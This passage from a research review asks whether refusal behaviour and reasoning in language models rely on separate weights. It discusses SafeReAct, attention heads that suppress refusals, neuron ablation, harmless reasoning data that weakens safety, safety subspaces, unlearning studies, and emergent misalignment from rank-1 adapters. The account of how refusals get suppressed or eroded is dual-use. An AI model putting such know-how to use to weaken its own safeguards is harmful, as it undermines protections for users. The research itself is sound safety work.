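| QLoRA, rank 16 | 58.0 / 38.3 | 59.2 / 98.7 |

With the rewritten text, QLoRA was safer than full fine-tuning and scored ten points higher on reasoning, slightly above the model before fine-tuning. These results suggest that familiar text and a restricted update both help and work best together, but QLoRA also ran at a fifth of the learning rate and for three times as many passes, which may account for some of the difference. The QLoRA run on the original text can't serve as a comparison because it learned nothing. A technical fault in that run seems possible, since the same settings taught refusal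 well with the rewritten text.

A proper test would use one reasoning model, one set of harmful requests, and two sets of refusals of equal length, one written by an outside author and one by the model itself. The experimenter would train the model separately on each set of refusals with full fine-tuning, rank-1 LoRA, and a random mask that trains as many parameters as the LoRA. Each of the six combinations would need its own learning-rate search and several seeds. The experimenter would save checkpoints throughout training and compare reasoning only between checkpoints with the same attack success and over-refusal rates.

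If familiar text preserves reasoning, training on the model's own refusals will preserve more of it than training on the outside author's, whether the update is full fine-tuning, LoRA or a random mask, and the kind of update will make little difference. If restricting the update preserves reasoning, LoRA and the random mask will both beat full fine-tuning, even on the outside author's refusals. Comparing LoRA with the mask would then show whether low rank matters. A third possibility is that text and restriction both work by keeping the model's outputs close to the original. Measuring drift in every run would test this, since runs with equal drift should then lose equal amounts of reasoning, whichever text and update produced them.

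## Whether safety and reasoning depend on separate weights

Methods that choose weights by function, such as training only a refusal circuit, assume that refusals and reasoning depend largely on different weights. This assumption combines three claims about the chosen weights:

1. They are sufficient: changing them alone can make the model refuse.
2. They are necessary: without them, the model stops refusing.
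3. They are separate: the model's reasoning does not need them.

Only the third claim would protect reasoning, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Switching off a house's main fuse is enough to darken the kitchen, and the kitchen light needs that fuse, but the fridge needs it too. Reasoning could likewise depend on the same weights as safety.

The first claim, that a set of weights is sufficient for a behaviour, is the easiest to support because many different sets probably are. Training only randomly chosen weights can teach a model new behaviour, and repeated searches of one model find refusal circuits with mostly different neurons.

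### Restoring refusals with a few adapters

SafeReAct, the method in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, made reasoning models refuse again with very little loss in mathematics. The paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, argues that reasoning training hides a model's refusals without erasing them. The method has four steps:

1. Score each weight by its size times the strength of the input it receives, once on reasoning problems and once on safety examples.
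2. Set to zero the weights that rank in the top 40% for reasoning but outside the top 30% for safety.
3. Give this pruned model harmful requests, each with a reminder not to produce harmful content, and record its internal vectors at every fifth layer.
4. Train rank-16 LoRA adapters that bring the original model's vectors on harmful requests closer to the recorded ones, while keeping its vectors on reasoning problems as they were.

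The table compares SafeReAct with Circuit Breaker, an earlier method that scrambles a model's internal vectors on harmful requests. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers on a test called JailbreakBench, then accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH500:

| Model | Before | Circuit Breaker | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33 / 88 / 81 | 2 / 85 / 79 | 0 / 87 / 80 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45 / 92 / 83 | 47 / 92 / 82 | 1 / 91 / 81 |
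| OpenThinker-7B | 43 / 93 / 78 | 41 / 85 / 73 | 0 / 91 / 76 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 / 94 / 85 | 17 / 86 / 82 | 0 / 94 / 84 |

SafeReAct nearly eliminated harmful answers and lowered scores on each mathematics test by at most two points. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 4% or less. The small drop in mathematics scores depended partly on tuning, though. With three other values of the constant that scales the training loss, the 7B model's GSM8K score fell by four to six points.

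The location of the adapters can't explain SafeReAct's success. Circuit Breaker used the same LoRA settings at the same layers, yet it made only one model much safer and lowered two others' GSM8K scores by eight points. For SafeReAct, the researchers chose every fifth layer to save computation and didn't check what those layers do. SafeReAct is therefore good evidence that a limited change is enough, but it doesn't test whether refusals and reasoning use separate weights.

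Even if a fine-tuning method preserved reasoning perfectly, that would not settle whether safety and reasoning depend on separate weights. Suppose a model has a single output with two weights, both equal to 1. The inputs are (1, 1) for a reasoning problem and (1, −1) for a harmful request, so the outputs are 2 and 0. Suppose also that the model refuses only if the output for the harmful request is 2. Changing the weights to (2, 0) raises that output to 2 and leaves the reasoning output at 2, although both tasks use both weights. If a mask let only the first weight change, that weight would have to rise to 3 for the model to refuse, which would raise the reasoning output to 4.

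The pruning step offers more direct evidence of separation. Removing the reasoning weights made two R1 distillations safer, while removing a random 20% of the weights did not. Refusals can apparently survive the loss of many weights that matter for reasoning. But the rule for choosing which weights to remove excluded those most important for safety, and the experiment didn't test whether reasoning survives without them. The rule can also select 10% to 40% of the weights, so the random control may have removed a different number. A model that can no longer reason may also seem safer because its answers are too poor to count as harmful.

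### Attention heads that suppress refusals

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the point at which a reasoning model abandons a refusal. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict from a model's internal vector whether it would refuse, and applied it at each token of the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, levelled off, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed piece of text closes the chain of thought. Models that did well on safety tests did not show this drop.

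To find the cause, the researchers fed each attention head's contribution at that point into the probe separately. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, had a strong effect against refusal. Switching off about 3% of the heads cut attack success on JailbreakBench from 31–32% to below 10% for the 7B and 8B distillations of R1.

Switching off a few heads is enough to bring many refusals back. These heads suppress refusal, so the result doesn't show which parts of the model produce it. The main results also don't include a control with random heads switched off, or a reasoning test with the chosen heads switched off. Yin and colleagues warn that such interventions can harm other abilities. The heads act where the model moves from its reasoning to its answer, a step it also needs for mathematics problems.

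The paper's final method uses the cliff to select training examples instead of weights. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the steepest drop reduced attack success to 3–6%. It lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by a point or less, while training on all 40,000 examples lowered them by 2 to 2.5 points. The main comparison has no random set of 700 examples, so the smaller loss may come simply from training on less data.

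### Broad effects of a rank-1 adapter

A small update can change behaviour far beyond the subject of its training data. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the phenomenon is, describes a 2025 setup that produces it with a single rank-1 adapter. The setup's training sets include bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports.

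The setup uses α = 256, so LoRA's formula multiplies the correction by 256, compared with 16 in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal adapters. Training few numbers doesn't limit how far the model's outputs can move. If the adapter changes a direction that later layers use on many subjects, it can affect all of them. Rank-1 training succeeds in teaching refusal, but an update that powerful could also disturb reasoning.

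### Removing the neurons that refusals need

Removal experiments test the second and third claims more directly. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, took harmful requests and reworded them slightly so that models would refuse them. They selected the MLP neurons whose activity rose most between the two versions, then set those neurons to zero. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random neurons. These are the average changes, in percentage points:

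| Neurons set to zero | Harmful answers | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Safety neurons | +13.3 | −18.2 |
| Random neurons | −2.2 | −7.3 |

The selected neurons were necessary for some refusals and also for mathematics. The size of the overlap is less certain because the search favours neurons that respond strongly, and silencing a very active neuron may disturb a model more than silencing a less active one, whatever the neuron does. Random neurons with equally strong activity would be a fairer control.

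The removal test in *SafeSeek* lowered a Llama model's GSM8K score by only 2.9 points, which is evidence of much less overlap. Together, the two results suggest that the overlap is partial and depends on how the search selects neurons.

### How harmless reasoning data can weaken refusals

If refusals and reasoning used entirely separate weights, training on harmless reasoning problems should do little to refusals. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 harmless problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, all with long chains of thought. They then tried to prevent the damage with a penalty. Harmful answers come from HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge:

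| Model | Training | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | none | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 |
| | reasoning data | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 |
| | reasoning data with penalty | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 |
| 7B | none | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 |
| | reasoning data | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 |
| | reasoning data with penalty | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 |

Training on harmless data roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers in both models. Zhu and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-14B, in small Gemma and Ministral models, or with a different mathematics dataset in the 3B model. However, they count a case only if reasoning holds steady or improves, and reasoning got worse in some of these runs.

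They looked for the cause by comparing two directions in the model's internal vectors. One runs from the average vector for complying with a harmful request to the average for refusing it. The other runs from wrong solutions to correct ones. From the middle layers on, the cosine between them was consistently negative, averaging about −0.13. A step of length 1 towards better reasoning therefore moves the vector about 0.13 away from refusal. This link is weak, and most of the change that improves reasoning has no effect along the refusal direction.

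After the reasoning training, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. A second probe, used to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. This fits the refusal cliff, where models also seem to detect harm but then don't refuse.

The penalty discourages movement along the refusal direction during training:

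L = L_reasoning + 0.5 · average over chosen layers of [(h − h₀) · s]²

Here h is the model's internal vector, h₀ is its value before fine-tuning, and s is the refusal direction. In the 7B model, applying the penalty to layers 15 to 19 restored safety. In the 3B model, applying it to layers 20 to 26 kept those layers from shifting, but later layers still shifted and the model remained unsafe. Safety returned only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32. Protecting the layers where refusal seems to be decided may therefore fail if other layers can still change.

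The benchmarks don't establish that the penalty left reasoning intact. Even before training, the 3B model's GPQA score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could hardly detect a loss. The 7B model became safer partly because it used long chains of thought less often, even though the method was meant to preserve reasoning.

The content of the reasoning used in training also affects safety. Yan and colleagues trained eight models on two versions of the same mathematics solutions, similar in length. One version contained lazy habits, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and the other had these edited out. Harmful answers increased in all eight models with the lazy version and decreased in five of them with the edited one. Overlap between the weights used for safety and reasoning can't explain that difference alone.

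The trade-off between safety and reasoning can appear without any training. Switching on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised its rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 23.1% and its mathematics accuracy from 11.7% to 42.9%, without changing any weights. The trade-off therefore does not show that the same weights serve both functions.

### Directions specific to safety

Refusals and reasoning may share individual weights but use different combinations of them, as in the example with two weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each model's original weights from its aligned weights and used singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions of that change. They fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics or harmful answers, and measured how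 much of each new update lay along those directions.

About the same share of the harmful update and the mathematics update lay along the alignment directions. If the directions were specific to safety, the harmful update's share should have been larger. When the researchers kept only the part of an update along the strongest alignment directions, mathematics training generally improved accuracy more than it did with random directions, and harmful training did more harm. These directions seem to have a large effect on behaviour of any kind.

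They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, but accuracy in mathematics fell faster. The findings also held for directions taken from training on safe answers alone, including training with DPO.

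The test could have missed a single direction specific to refusal, because even the smallest set of directions contained 1% of those available, or about 20 in a matrix with 2,048. Ponkshe and colleagues also studied how later training erodes safety, which is the reverse of the safety tax. Their results are still evidence against trying to protect one ability by simply blocking the main directions in which another was trained.

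### Whether knowing the location helps

Work on *unlearning*, which trains a model to forget chosen facts and keep the rest, has tested with better controls whether the choice of weights matters. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used questions about invented authors, and first compared three methods of finding the relevant MLP weights with a random choice of the same size. The score is the area under the curve of forgetting against retention, so it covers the whole training run. In Llama-3.1-8B, random weights scored 0.529 and the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In OLMo2-7B, random weights scored 0.582 and the best method scored 0.542.

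The methods might simply have found the wrong weights. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones:

1. Train the whole model on the facts it should keep.
2. Train a random 10% of the MLP's value vectors, which are columns of the down projection, on the facts it should later forget.
3. Make the model forget those facts by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

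Across four unlearning methods and two models, with five seeds each, knowing which weights stored the knowledge made no significant difference to unlearning. Changing weights in one place could apparently cancel what the model had learned in another. Similarly, even if a search finds the weights that produce refusals, training other weights may work just as well.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion, that knowing which weights store information helps to erase it. The researchers inserted the personal details of invented people into models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and stored each group's details in its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details in the models' answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When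 the researchers supplied the correct locations, even a simple gradient method erased the details thoroughly and resisted these attacks.

Two differences between the studies may explain their conflicting results. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether forgotten facts could return, which an ordinary score for forgetting can miss. They also stored the facts to forget and the facts to keep in different weights. In the other experiment, the whole model had learned the facts to keep, so the target weights could have held some of them too. Restricting fine-tuning to chosen weights should help most when the two kinds of knowledge are already in separate weights, and nobody deliberately separated refusals from reasoning in the models used for safety experiments.

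How the components are chosen also matters. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning and editing results differed greatly between selection methods, and they favoured the layers that look up facts. Even with well-chosen layers, the learning rate needs tuning. In the paper's earlier version (2024), which edited 16 facts in Gemma-7B by changing only those layers, accuracy on the facts to be kept was 98.0% at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 69.8% at 10⁻⁴.

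How much safety and reasoning depend on separate weights may vary between models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms, models whose internal representations overlapped less lost less of what they were meant to keep. If refusals and reasoning behave the same way, a mask that protects reasoning in one model could fail to protect it in another, even when the search for safety weights works equally well in both.
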